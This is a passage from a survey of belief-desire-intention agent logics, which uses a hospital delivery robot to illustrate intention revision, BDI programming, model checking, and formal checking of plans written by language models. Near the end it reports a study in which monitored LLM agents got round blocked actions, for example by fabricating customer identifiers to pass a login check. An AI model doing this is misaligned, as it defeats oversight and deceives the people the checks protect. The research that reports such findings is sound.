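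The single-minded robot has a less obvious problem. Since it intended to do both jobs, it also intended to do each of them, by the possible-worlds rule. It can still deliver the sample and it can still scan the floor, so it has to keep both intentions. By agglomeration it then intends to do both jobs together, which strong realism forbids. Under these axioms, a single-minded robot therefore cannot consistently learn that the lift is locked. The single-minded rule applies to each intention separately, so it preserves two intentions that are each achievable but conflict with each other.

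Time is linear in Cohen and Levesque's logic, so their fanatical robot may drop the goal of scanning the floor once it decides to take the ramp, because it then believes that it will never scan. But this condition is too permissive. Even with the lift open, the robot could decide to take the ramp, come to believe that it would never scan, and drop the goal for that reason. Believing that something will never happen is a poor test of whether it is impossible when the agent's own decisions determine what happens.

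The open-minded robot can act sensibly by giving up only the scan, but its rule equally allows it to give up the delivery too. The robot in the last row has a rule for choosing what to give up, but only because a designer foresaw that someone might lock the lift.

### Ranking goals

Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, settle conflicts by giving the agent a strict ranking of its goals. The goals need not be compatible. At every step, the agent works out which ones to pursue:

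1. Let C be the set of all paths that its knowledge allows.
2. Take the goal with the highest priority. If some path in C satisfies it, the goal is active, and C keeps only the paths that satisfy it. If no path does, the goal is inactive, and C stays as it was.
3. Do the same with the next goal, and so on down the list.

The agent's chosen goals are whatever is true on all the paths left in C. They are always consistent with one another and with what the agent knows.

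In Khan and Lespérance's example, someone wants to be rich, to get a PhD and to be happy, in that order of priority. Getting a PhD is incompatible with being rich and with being happy, so at first she pursues wealth and happiness. Then she goes bankrupt and can no longer be rich. Getting a PhD becomes an active goal, and happiness becomes inactive because it conflicts with the PhD.

Something similar happens to the robot if the hospital adds a third goal of never making noise, ranked below the two jobs.

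| | Deliver the sample | Scan the floor | Never make noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift open | active | active | inactive |
| Lift locked | active | inactive | active |

When the porter locks the lift, the robot gives up the scan and takes the ramp, which is silent. If the porter unlocks the lift before the robot has moved, the scan becomes active again. This is why the agent keeps its inactive goals instead of deleting them.

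Khan and Lespérance require goals to be ranked without ties. They criticise an earlier theory by Shapiro and Brewka that allows ties, because an agent may then break a tie differently after each action and change its goals when nothing relevant has happened. The drawback of a strict ranking is that no number of lower-ranked goals can outweigh a higher-ranked one, so a robot that ranks a single delivery first will give up ten scans to make it.

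#### Re-optimising or keeping commitments

The person in the example stops pursuing happiness although it is still possible and she has not achieved it. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that chosen goals in their account are less persistent than Bratman's intentions. *Rational Agents* (Khan 2018) develops this "optimizing" agent further and adds a "committed" one, which keeps its current intentions even when it gets the chance to pursue an incompatible goal of higher priority.

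Suppose delivery ranks above scanning, but both the lift and the ramp are closed, so the robot decides to scan. Just before it starts, the ramp reopens. An optimizing robot takes the ramp and delivers the sample. A committed robot scans as planned, which leaves it with 1 unit, too little for the ramp. The optimizing robot does better here because it loses nothing by switching. If the ramp and the scanning area were at opposite ends of the building and the ramp kept opening and closing, the optimizing robot might spend the day driving back and forth.

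#### Subgoals

An agent that gives up a goal should usually also give up what it was doing for the sake of that goal. Khan and Lespérance suggest that when the agent adopts a subgoal ψ for a goal φ, it should add ψ ∧ φ to its list of goals instead of ψ alone. Dropping φ removes every goal on the list that implies φ, so this removes the subgoal too. If φ becomes impossible, so does ψ ∧ φ, which therefore becomes inactive.

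The arrangement does not work when somebody else achieves the goal. Suppose the robot has the subgoal of riding the ramp in order to deliver the sample, but a nurse carries the sample to the ward. Only "ride the ramp" is then left of "ride the ramp and deliver the sample". The robot can still do that, so the subgoal stays active. Cohen and Levesque's relativised goals handle this case better. If the robot wants to ride the ramp only relative to having the delivery as a goal, it may drop the subgoal once the sample has arrived.

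### Revision as an operation

Commitment rules describe how long an intention lasts. One can also treat revision as an operation that takes an agent's old attitudes and new information and returns new attitudes. Van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge took some first steps in *Towards a Theory of Intention Revision* (2007). They argue that one cannot study how intentions are revised in isolation, because intentions depend on beliefs about the future and about the agent's abilities.

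A common method is to state postulates, which are conditions any reasonable revision should meet. Khan and Lespérance discuss a set by da Costa Pereira and colleagues for an agent that acquires a new desire. The agent should always choose the most preferred feasible set of goals. If the new desire conflicts with an intention that the agent likes at least as much, nothing should change. If the agent likes the new desire at least as much as every intention that conflicts with it, the desire should replace them.

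Khan and Lespérance consider these postulates sound, but the postulates fail in two kinds of case. If the new desire ties with the only intention it conflicts with, the agent must both keep and replace that intention. The postulates also fail when a conflict involves three goals. Suppose the robot intends to do both jobs by using the lift and then acquires a weak desire to be quiet. Quiet is compatible with the delivery alone and with the scan alone, but not with both. Because no single intention conflicts with it, the last postulate trivially requires the robot to adopt it. The robot would then have to give up one of its jobs for a desire it cares less about, which violates the requirement to choose the most preferred set.

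#### Revising beliefs and intentions together

van Zee and colleagues avoid the three-goal problem by testing whole sets of intentions. Their agent has a database of dated actions, which must be coherent with its strong beliefs in the sense that it could carry out the whole sequence. Let I be its old intentions, i a new one and I′ the result. There are five postulates:

- I′ is coherent with the agent's beliefs.
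- If i alone is coherent with the beliefs, I′ contains i.
- If the agent can simply add i to I, it keeps everything.
- I′ contains nothing except i and members of I.
- The agent drops no more than it has to, so no larger set drawn from I and i is coherent.

When the agent receives a new belief and a new intention together, it first revises its beliefs, following standard postulates for belief revision, and then revises its intentions. Its intentions never affect its strong beliefs, since that would be wishful thinking.

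Van Zee and colleagues also prove a representation theorem, by which an operation satisfies the postulates if and only if it works as follows. Each state of belief has a ranking of possible situations by plausibility, and the agent's new beliefs describe the most plausible situations in which the news is true. Each set of intentions has a selection function, which picks I′ on the basis of the new beliefs and i. (The theorem covers plans up to a fixed time, so that a single formula can express everything the agent believes.) The part about intentions is less informative than the part about beliefs, because the conditions on the selection function only restate the five postulates. The theorem does not reduce the agent's choices to a ranking of its intentions.

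Suppose the robot intends to take the lift at time 0 and scan the floor at time 1, and then learns that the lift is locked. It must drop the lift but keep the scan, because it could still wait and then scan. The postulates therefore require the robot to scan the floor and leave the sample behind, even if the delivery matters far more. Without goals, the database cannot represent that the ramp would serve the same purpose as the lift. If the planner then adds the ramp as an intention at time 0, the robot must accept it and drop the scan, because new intentions always take precedence, so whether the change is wise depends entirely on the planner.

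Whether an agent keeps a goal can also depend on whether it takes in changes together or one at a time. In van Zee and colleagues' example, an agent intends to go to the dentist and then out to eat. It learns that it cannot eat after the dentist, and forms an intention to see a film instead. If it takes in both changes at once, it keeps the dentist and adds the film. If it takes in the new belief first, it may keep the meal and cancel the dentist. The film then replaces the meal, leaving only the film.

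Van Zee and colleagues show that operations of this kind exist by constructing one that keeps the earliest intentions. When their household robot Bobby learns that it cannot afford both food and cleaning equipment, it keeps the intention to buy food because that comes first. This rule settles every conflict, but the order of purchases is a poor guide to their importance.

### Choosing among whole futures

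Leask, in *GROVE*, a doctoral thesis, replaces separate revisions with a single choice that the agent makes afresh at every step. The agent has goals, a library of plans and preferences over ways of carrying them out. In each cycle it does the following:

1. It updates its beliefs.
2. It adds new goals and removes those that it has achieved or no longer wants.
3. It works out the ways of combining its plans, possibly switching back and forth between them, and discards any combination in which one action would make a later one impossible.
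4. It finds the most preferred continuations that fit what it has already done, and performs the first action of one of them.

Revising an intention means that a different continuation has become the most preferred. Leask illustrates this with Singh's cafeteria worker. If a customer cancels the coffee just after the worker has picked up a cup, the worker pours tea into that cup rather than putting it down and starting again, because that is the best continuation.

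An agent can rank continuations by benefit, the total value of the goals they achieve minus the cost of the remaining actions. Suppose the delivery is worth 5, the scan is worth 3, and each unit of battery costs 1. With the lift open, doing both jobs has a benefit of 8 − 3 = 5, while only making the delivery by lift has a benefit of 5 − 1 = 4. Once the porter locks the lift, delivering by the ramp has a benefit of 5 − 2 = 3 and doing the scan has a benefit of 3 − 2 = 1, so the robot takes the ramp. Unlike in a strict ranking, several small goals can together outweigh a large one.

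Leask proves that a GROVE agent with this ranking satisfies five postulates of rationality by Grant and colleagues. Its beliefs are consistent, its intentions are feasible, consistent and not yet achieved, and no other set of intentions has a greater benefit. In a changing environment, the agent's intentions are feasible in each cycle, but it may still fail to achieve them.

Intentions in GROVE are fairly stable even without a commitment rule. An agent that has completed half of a plan has only the other half left to do, so it will switch only to a plan that is considerably better.

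Leask counts a goal as an intention only if the agent achieves it in *all* the most preferred continuations. If the lift is locked and the robot values both jobs equally, it has two equally good continuations and intends neither job until it moves. This seems wrong if intentions are supposed to let others plan around the agent. A person with two equally good options can choose one on Monday and tell a colleague, even if they can't act until Friday.

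The calculation also grows quickly. Two plans of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. Leask therefore adds a bounded version that considers only a sample of the possible futures.

### How often should an agent reconsider?

A theory in which the agent finds the best option at every step assumes that deliberation takes no time, but the world may change while the agent deliberates. In a story by van Zee and colleagues, the first version of an agent called Bobby goes to buy beer, turns back to clean the house when someone asks it to, and is then asked to clear snow off a car. It finishes none of these tasks because it always puts the newest one first. A later version keeps to its schedule and cannot rearrange it. When cleaning takes from noon until three, it misses the shopping it had planned for two o'clock, so there is no dinner.

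Ideally, an agent would deliberate only when the improvement to its plans would outweigh the effort of deliberating. Leask attributes a formal version of this idea to Russell and Wefald. Suppose, for example, that correcting a plan that has gone wrong gains 10 points and each check loses 1 point. A check is then worthwhile only if there is more than a 10% chance that the plan has gone wrong since the last one. But an agent cannot know exactly what deliberation will achieve without deliberating, so it has to estimate.

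In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff studied the trade-off experimentally. They compared "bold" agents, which carry out their whole plan before reconsidering, with "cautious" ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. They also varied how fast the environment changed and how much time the agents had for planning. Leask reports that the best degree of commitment depended on the rate of change. Agents that dropped impossible intentions at once usually did better than blindly committed ones.

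Schut and Wooldridge later let agents estimate the value of deliberating while they were running. According to Leask, these agents became less committed as their environment changed faster. In further experiments, Schut and Wooldridge varied how much agents could observe and how reliable their actions were, but the environment's rate of change had the greatest effect on performance. Agents that followed a policy computed in advance achieved more than those that made estimates while running, though they used more resources overall.

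In Kinny and Georgeff's experiments, the most effective agents reconsidered only in response to certain changes in the environment. For the hospital robot, such changes would include a locked lift, a cancelled test or a new request. A designer would have to list these changes in advance, but that is easier than predicting what the robot should do about each one.

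## Do working agent programs obey these logics?

A BDI program stores its beliefs, goals and intentions as entries in memory, not as trees of possible worlds, so whether it obeys a BDI logic depends on how it adds and removes these entries. Rao explained in 1996 that programmers work this way because the logics are so expressive that proving theorems or checking models in them takes too much computation. He therefore designed AgentSpeak, a small programming language based on the existing system PRS, and gave it exact rules for how a program runs.

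### How a BDI program runs

De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures*, describe a cycle that BDI programs share. In each cycle, the interpreter (the software that runs the program):

1. collects new events, such as a user's request or a subgoal from the previous cycle;
2. updates the agent's beliefs from its sensors;
3. chooses plans for the new events;
4. carries out one step of an intention.

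The plans come from a library. Each has an event that triggers it, a context that the agent must believe, and a body of steps. Here is a small library for the hospital robot:

| Plan | Event | Context | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round | Request for a round | none | Subgoal "deliver", then subgoal "scan" |
| Use lift | Subgoal "deliver" | Lift open, at least 1 unit | Lift |
| Use ramp | Subgoal "deliver" | At least 2 units | Ramp |
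| Scan floor | Subgoal "scan" | At least 2 units | Scan |

An intention is a stack of plans. A request from outside starts a new stack, and a plan for a subgoal goes on top of the plan that needs it. The interpreter works on the top plan, removes it when it is finished, and continues with the one below. Suppose the robot has 3 units, the lift is open, and someone requests a round.

| Cycle | Event | Stack, top plan first | Step |
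|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request for a round | Round | Create the subgoal "deliver" |
| 2 | Subgoal "deliver" | Use lift, Round | Take the lift |
| 3 | none | Round | Create the subgoal "scan" |
| 4 | Subgoal "scan" | Scan floor, Round | Scan |

In the second cycle, the robot could also have used the ramp plan, since it had enough power. *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, by Bordini, Fisher and colleagues, describes an interpreter that takes the first suitable plan in the order the programmer wrote them. If the programmer had listed the ramp first, the robot would have had 1 unit left and no plan for scanning. The interpreter discards an event for which it finds no plan, so the "Round" plan would wait forever for the scan. This resembles blind commitment, except that the robot would no longer be trying to complete the scan.

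### The gap between logic and program

Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2017), in *BDI logics for BDI architectures*, identify three fundamental problems that remain after decades of work:

- The logics and the programs developed separately, and neither influenced the other.
- Few logics deal with the revision of intentions or with desires that contradict one another, and there is no agreed logic of intention.
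- Few publications study how intention interacts with action, planning and the revision of beliefs.

They recommend connecting research on intention with research on planning and belief revision, as the database theories of intention do.

The robot that takes the ramp never works out whether it will have enough power for the scan. Given both jobs and 3 units, a planner would find a plan that includes the lift and the scan. In *Incorporating Planning into BDI Systems*, Meneguzzi, Zorzo and colleagues observe that the most common BDI programs do no planning, which makes it hard for them to cope with unforeseen events. Their method translates an agent's beliefs and goals into a planning problem, solves it with a planner called Graphplan, and translates the solution back.

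The programs also record what each intention is for. The robot's stack shows that it is riding the lift to deliver the sample, and delivering the sample as part of a round. According to *Refinement of Intentions*, neither Cohen and Levesque's theory nor Rao and Georgeff's accounts for this relation between higher-level and lower-level intentions. If the hospital cancels the round, a program can delete the stack, but in either logic someone has to specify separately which other intentions the robot should drop.

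To find out whether a program obeys a principle of BDI logic, one first has to decide which of its entries count as beliefs, desires and intentions. Bordini and Moreira (2004), in *Proving BDI properties of agent-oriented programming languages*, do this for AgentSpeak. They then examine which of nine principles it satisfies. Rao and Georgeff based the principles on Bratman's "asymmetry thesis", that it is irrational to intend something while believing that one will not do it, but not irrational to intend it without believing that one will. Three of the principles concern belief and intention:

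- I φ → ¬B ¬φ should always hold.
- I φ → B φ should not always hold.
- B φ → I φ should not always hold.

The last two are easy to satisfy, because each needs only one counterexample. At the start, the robot can intend to deliver the sample without believing that it will, and it believes that it has 3 units without intending to have them.

Whether a program obeys the first principle depends on which beliefs it can store. Many BDI languages store only positive facts, such as "the lift is open", so the robot cannot store a belief that contradicts its intention. Jason, a practical version of AgentSpeak, also allows negative facts. A Jason robot could store the belief that it will not deliver the sample and still carry on with the delivery, because the basic cycle never compares beliefs with intentions and leaves the programmer to keep them consistent.

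### Goals as states and goals as procedures

A declarative goal is a state to reach, and a procedural goal is a procedure to run. The robot's library contains only procedural goals. The word "deliver" is a label that helps the interpreter find a plan, and nothing connects it to the condition d, that the robot has delivered the sample. This can go wrong in several ways:

- A nurse carries the sample to the ward just after the robot has chosen the lift plan. The robot takes the lift anyway.
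- The lift stops at the wrong floor. The robot has finished the lift plan, so it treats the delivery as done and starts on the scan.
- Two goals conflict. The robot cannot notice this by comparing them, because it has not stored the conditions they are meant to bring about.

An agent drops a declarative goal when it comes to believe that the goal is true. De Silva and colleagues explain that there is generally no change of belief that makes an agent drop a procedural goal. They classify PRS, Jason and Jadex as procedural languages, and GOAL and 2APL as declarative.

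A programmer can imitate declarative goals in a procedural language, for example by adding a plan for "deliver" that does nothing if the robot already believes d, and ending the lift plan with a test of whether d is true. De Silva and colleagues cite work by Hübner and others that develops such patterns for Jason, including conditions for giving up. The approach works if the programmer applies the pattern everywhere, but the interpreter will not detect a missing test.

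### GOAL and its program logic

de Boer and colleagues blame procedural goals for the gap between logics and programs. A logic with a symbol for goals cannot describe a program that stores only procedures. Their language GOAL, which stores beliefs and goals as sets of sentences, comes with a logic for proving what its programs do.

A GOAL program consists of rules of the form φ → do(a), meaning that the agent may do a if φ is true of its beliefs and goals. Writing G for "has the goal", three rules are enough for the robot:

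G d → do(lift)

G d ∧ ¬G s → do(ramp)

G s → do(scan)

The robot also needs enough battery for each action. If it starts with the goal d ∧ s, it also has the goals d and s. It may take the lift or scan first, but the second rule prevents it from taking the ramp while it still has to scan.

To describe what an action does, de Boer and colleagues use the notation {φ} a {ψ}. It means that if φ is true before the agent attempts a, then ψ is true afterwards. GOAL satisfies the following law for every action except one that explicitly drops a goal:

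{G φ} a {B φ ∨ G φ}

After the action, the agent either believes φ or still has φ as a goal. This is the single-step form of blind commitment, and it holds for every GOAL program because the interpreter removes a goal only when the agent believes it has achieved that goal.

The programmer has to specify how each action changes the agent's beliefs, and the changes in its goals then follow. For example, suppose the robot has the goal s, that it has scanned the floor, and takes the lift. By the law, it then believes s or still has s as a goal. Taking the lift does not make the robot believe s, so s is still a goal.

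Programmers can also make an agent less stubborn. Let low mean that the robot has less than 2 units, and add the rule

B low ∧ G s → do(drop(s))

This removes every goal that entails s, including d ∧ s, and keeps d. The robot can therefore give up the scan and still deliver the sample. GOAL has no agglomeration, so it avoids the contradiction that a locked lift caused under Rao and Georgeff's single-minded rule.

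If the robot has delivered the sample but not yet scanned, and somebody gives the sample back, d is supposed to become a goal again because the robot still has the goal d ∧ s. (The formal definition of an action's effects only removes goals, so it needs an extra clause to restore d.)

GOAL also assumes a fair scheduler, meaning that if an action stays possible from some moment on, the agent will eventually try it. The robot cannot put off its scan forever. Cohen and Levesque ruled out endless delay by assuming something about agents in general, whereas an engineer can build a scheduler that gives each action a turn.

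Fairness does not always guarantee that an agent reaches its goal. De Boer and colleagues' main example is a shopping agent that has to buy two books online. It searches for a book on the shop's main page, puts it in the cart and pays from the cart page. They offer a proof that the program is correct, but the rules as listed allow the agent to get stuck. With both books in the cart, the agent may return to the main page instead of paying. It then has nothing left to search for, cannot pay from that page and has no rule for going back to the cart. The scheduler is still fair, because the agent was able to pay only briefly. A rule for reopening the cart page would let the agent recover, and a rule against leaving that page with both books in the cart would prevent the problem.

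### A common definition of goals

Programmers use "goal" for other things besides states to reach and procedures to run. Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, propose a definition that covers them all. A goal represents the courses of events that an agent prefers and has chosen to put effort into bringing about. A temporal formula can describe these courses of events:

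| Kind of goal | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve | Deliver the sample | F d |
| Maintain | Never make noise | G ¬n |
| Maintain for a time | Make no noise until the sample is delivered | ¬n U d |
| Restore | Recharge whenever the battery is low (c: charged) | G(¬c → F c) |
| Query | Find out whether the lift works (w) | F(B w ∨ B ¬w) |
| Perform | Take the lift | F DONE lift |

(In this table G means "always", as in temporal logic. The last example could also be a procedural goal to take either the lift or the ramp, which shows that a procedural goal need not be a complete plan.)

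A tester could use the same formulas to specify what a program should do. According to van Riemsdijk and colleagues, goals differ from such specifications because an agent pursues its goals and can use them when making decisions. They concede that a program could in principle consist only of plans that happen to achieve the right results. But an agent that stores its goals explicitly can look for another plan when one fails for an unforeseen reason.

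Some of the formulas require less than the descriptions suggest. A robot that wrongly comes to believe the lift works still satisfies the query goal. The recharging formula requires only that the robot always be charged again at some later time, so the robot could leave its battery low for a week unless a deadline is added.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also describe what an agent does with a goal after adopting it. The agent keeps the goal suspended until it has time to pursue it, then activates it, generates a plan and carries out the plan. It can suspend the goal again if something more important comes up, and drop it once it is achieved or impossible. Most languages support only part of this. De Silva and colleagues report that few languages let a programmer give an agent a temporal formula as a goal, apart from special cases such as achieving or maintaining a condition.

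### Checking a program

Instead of proving by hand that a program is correct, one can use model checking, an automatic search through everything the program might do. Suppose the interpreter may choose either plan for the delivery, and we want to know whether the robot always ends up believing that it has finished both jobs:

F(B d ∧ B s)

After a request for a round, the program has only two possible runs, depending on whether it chooses the lift or the ramp. Each run lasts four cycles. The runs share the starting state and the state after the first cycle, and each then has three states of its own, making eight in total. The formula is true of the run with the lift and false of the run with the ramp, which a model checker would report as a counterexample. The programmer could then forbid the ramp while a scan is outstanding.

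Larger programs have far more states, because each additional fact that may be true or false can double the number of states. Bordini and colleagues translate AgentSpeak programs into forms that two existing model checkers, Spin and Java PathFinder, can search. To keep the number of states finite, the programmer has to limit the number of beliefs, waiting events, messages and active plans. If a run exceeds a limit, the search stops with an error instead of skipping the run. Bordini and colleagues also developed a way to remove parts of a program that cannot affect whether the formula holds.

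In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) recommend model checking for robots in places such as nuclear sites. In their example, a rover patrols a store of radioactive waste, takes readings at a series of waypoints and keeps its distance from the drums. They propose that a BDI agent make the rover's main decisions. One suitable language for the agent is Gwendolen, whose model checker, AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), examines the code that the rover will actually run, so there is no separate model that might differ from it. The check runs before the mission, so it does not slow the rover down.

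AJPF can check formulas about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest checking that the rover will eventually believe it has reached its destination:

F B at_destination

Such a check covers the rover's decisions, but not the accuracy of its sensors. A rover with a faulty position sensor could satisfy the formula in the wrong part of the building. The result also depends on what the checker assumes about the surroundings. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a rover that meets an obstacle on the way to one waypoint and goes to another instead. If the first waypoint is its destination and the obstacle never moves, no program can get the rover there, so the formula can be true only if the rover is mistaken about its position.

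### Generating plans from alternating-time logic

A model checker for alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can also produce plans, since it can output a strategy that makes a formula true. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* presents ATLantis, a tool that turns such strategies into AgentSpeak plans. The user describes the agents, their actions and a goal. For every combination of things the agent might know or be unsure about, the tool uses the model checker MCMAS to look for a strategy, then writes a plan whose context is that combination.

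The test case is a game on a grid with four rows and three columns. Two agents, unsure of their own and each other's positions, have to mine a treasure together, and each may mine only once. An agent's information about a row is a non-empty set of the four possible rows, which allows 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possibilities, and a column allows 2³ − 1 = 7. Covering the row and column of both agents takes 15 × 7 × 15 × 7 = 11,025 plans for one agent. ATLantis generated them in just under five minutes, and the agents found the treasure. But one more fact with four possible values would multiply the number of plans by 15, and the tool has not been tested on larger problems.

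The plans are less reliable than the use of ATL suggests. A strategy is usually called uniform if it selects the same action in situations the agent cannot tell apart, but the paper uses the term for a strategy that is the only one that works. In the game, ATLantis skips the search for uniform strategies. The paper also counts a goal as achievable if each possible situation has a strategy that works, even if the agent doesn't know which situation it is in. By this standard, the hospital robot that did not know which lift button to press could do both jobs.

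Another problem is that an agent drops its current plan whenever its beliefs change and takes the one for its new beliefs, so it may only ever perform the first action of each plan. In the example, one agent is close to the treasure when it switches to a plan that has it move into a wall, so it stays where it is. Each plan may lead to the treasure if the agent completes it, but a series of first steps from different plans may not. Singh's rule for selecting actions has the same flaw.

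ATLantis also assumes that the other agents know everything relevant and that actions have fixed results. It suits small, predictable environments where writing thousands of plans by hand would be tedious.

### Replacing parts of the cycle with learned models

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys systems in which machine learning takes over parts of the BDI cycle. For example, a neural network may turn camera images into beliefs, or a language model may help manage goals and intentions. Like Ricci and colleagues, Agiollo and Omicini worry about "eliminativism", the tendency to ignore notions such as belief and intention because a learned model seems to work without them. They accept that leaving these notions out can be a quicker way to build a capable agent, but think it undermines the engineering of larger systems.

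How much is lost depends on which part the learned model replaces.

| What the learned model does | What one can still check | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Turns images into beliefs | How the program responds to any belief | Assurance that the beliefs are true |
| Chooses among suitable plans | Whatever holds for every possible choice | Results that rely on a fixed order of plans |
| Writes new plans | Each plan once it exists | A check of the whole library in advance |
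| Keeps beliefs as ordinary text | The agent's actions | An exact meaning for "believes" |

A learned model that chooses between the robot's lift and ramp plans might nearly always choose the lift. The checker must still allow for either choice, so a programmer who needs a guarantee has to change the ramp plan.

The loss in the last row is the most serious for a BDI logic. An AgentSpeak robot believes that the lift is open if that statement is in its belief list or follows from the list by fixed rules. A language model's notes might contain both "the lift is open" and "the lift is out of order", and no general rule determines which of these the agent believes. Formulas such as B d therefore no longer have a definite truth value. Agiollo and Omicini treat such notes as equivalent to a belief list, which helps when comparing designs but does not provide the missing rule.

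Luckcuck and colleagues would restrict learned models to narrow tasks such as recognising objects, and leave the main decisions to a BDI program. This seems right for a rover among drums of radioactive waste, where the possible tasks are few and mistakes can have serious consequences. It is less suitable for a household robot that must handle requests nobody anticipated, because its programmers would have to write a suitable plan for each one.

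## How can planned actions be checked against a stated goal?

Someone who receives a plan for the hospital robot can check whether the plan reaches the goal, whether the robot's declared strategy allows each step, and whether the plan fits the robot's other commitments. A plan can pass any two of these checks and fail the third.

Suppose a robot's goal is F(d ∧ s), meaning that at some moment it has both delivered the sample and scanned the floor. Its declared strategy is to deliver first and scan afterwards, written do(d ∧ ¬s); do(s). The strategy licenses a step if the whole strategy can still succeed after it. The robot has 3 units of battery and has promised a nurse that it will be free from time 2 on. Nobody interferes.

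| Plan | Reaches the goal | Strategy licenses every step | Free from time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, scan | yes | yes | yes |
| Lift, wait | no | yes | yes |
| Scan, lift | yes | no | yes |
| Lift, wait, scan | yes | yes | no |
| Ramp, scan | no | no | yes |

The plan "ramp, scan" leaves too little power for the scan. "Lift, wait" breaks no rule but stops too early. "Scan, lift" completes both jobs, but in an order the strategy does not allow.

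If the goal also requires "no noise", it becomes F(d ∧ s) ∧ G ¬n. "Lift, scan" no longer passes, because the lift makes noise at the first step. No other plan passes either, since the robot cannot do both jobs quietly. The lift was just as noisy under the old goal, but the check covers only stated requirements, so passing it gave no assurance about noise.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) places checks at several points in an agent's cycle. A filter checks whether the agent should adopt a plan, and a monitor checks whether circumstances still support the plan while the agent carries it out. The robot needs both if the nurse may ask for its help after it has set off.

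### Plans written by a language model

A model checker such as AJPF can examine a BDI program's own code. A language model usually writes its plan in English, which a model checker cannot read, so something has to translate the plan first. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, let a language model do this. The translation has five parts:

1. Each fact becomes a variable that is true or false.
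2. The starting situation gives the variables their first values.
3. Each action becomes a rule that changes some variables if the action's precondition is true.
4. A counter called "stage" makes the actions happen in the planned order.
5. The goal becomes a formula of the form F goal.

The first four parts define a Kripke structure, which consists of states, the permitted steps between them, and a list of the facts true at each state. The model checker NuSMV then looks for a run that misses the goal. It can do this by writing the whole search as one formula. Let x₀ be the starting state and xᵢ the state after i steps:

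Init(x₀) ∧ Trans(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬Goal(x₀, …, xₖ)

If a solver finds values that make this true, they describe a run that obeys all the rules and still fails. That run is the counterexample. For "ramp, scan" it looks like this, with the last state repeating for ever:

| Stage | Battery | Delivered | Scanned | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | no | no | Ramp |
| 1 | 1 | yes | no | Scan |
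| 2 | 1 | yes | no | none |

The battery drops to 1 before the scan, so the scan changes nothing. A planner can determine from this table that the delivery must use one less unit of battery.

The recipe accepts some bad plans if followed literally. In the plan "scan, ramp, lift", the robot has 1 unit after the scan, so the precondition for the ramp is false and the ramp rule does nothing. The lift then delivers the sample, so F(d ∧ s) is true even though the robot cannot perform the ramp step. The formula also accepts a plan that reaches its goal and later undoes it. A designer can fix the first fault by adding a variable that records any failed precondition, and the second by requiring the goal to be true at the last stage.

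### Did the model checker help?

Ramani and colleagues tested the method on plans from PlanBench, a benchmark of planning tasks for language models. They simplified its verification task to a choice between "valid" and "invalid". They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, with GPT-5 set to low reasoning effort, and gave each model one worked example of a translation. For comparison, they asked each model directly whether the plan was valid. The figures below are percentages. Precision is the share of plans called valid that were valid, recall is the share of valid plans that were called valid, and F1 combines the two.

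| Model and method | No verdict | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with model checker | 34.61 | 52.06 | 59.19 | 45.54 | 51.48 |
| GPT-4o directly | 0 | 80.37 | 97.00 | 67.99 | 79.95 |
| GPT-5 with model checker | 6.87 | 95.89 | 99.44 | 93.34 | 96.30 |
| GPT-5 directly | 0 | 99.59 | 99.65 | 99.65 | 99.65 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o both judged plans more accurately without the model checker. The gap is larger than the table suggests, because the scores leave out plans whose translations had errors that stopped NuSMV from reading them. If those plans count as failures, GPT-5 with the checker judged about 89% of the plans correctly and GPT-4o about 34%. Even on the plans that did get a verdict, GPT-4o with the checker scored lower than it would have by calling every plan valid, since about 56% of them were. GPT-5 also took about three times as long with the checker.

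With the checker, GPT-5 rejected valid plans more often than it accepted invalid ones (about 3.6% of all cases versus about 0.3%, by the reported figures). But Ramani and colleagues also found cases in which GPT-5's formal model passed the check without fully matching the plan it was meant to represent. They do not say how many plans they tested, and they leave classifying the errors to later work.

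One reason to use formal rules anyway is that an engineer can inspect and correct them. The engineer can read the rule for the ramp and see whether it uses 2 units, but a bare "valid" gives them nothing to correct. Direct judgement may also work less well on other kinds of plans. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) studies this using a class of formal languages that researchers use to describe what transformers, the networks behind language models, can recognise. For a fixed set of objects, plan checking falls within this class if no action ever makes a true fact false. Some ordinary planning domains fall outside the class.

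*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce the safety of language-model agents. The 2025 experiment is one of four in the survey that apply model checking to plans before the agent acts. Such a check can stop a bad plan before it does harm, but it needs the complete plan in advance, and most deployed agents decide on later steps only after seeing the results of earlier ones. The systems in the survey handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. None of the studies applies model checking to realistic long tasks, such as software repairs that may take hundreds of actions.

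Checking each action just before the agent performs it doesn't require a complete plan, but it doesn't show whether the actions will achieve the goal. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a monitor checked the actions of two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on customer-service tasks. The monitor blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as making up customer identifiers to get past a login check. The survey gives this finding its lowest grade of certainty because it rests on a single study. Another system, Agent-C, makes the model write a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's compliance with rules about the order of actions from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success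 from 66.1% to 70.6%. This suggests that checking single steps works better when the check also provides a permitted alternative.

### When the translation is wrong

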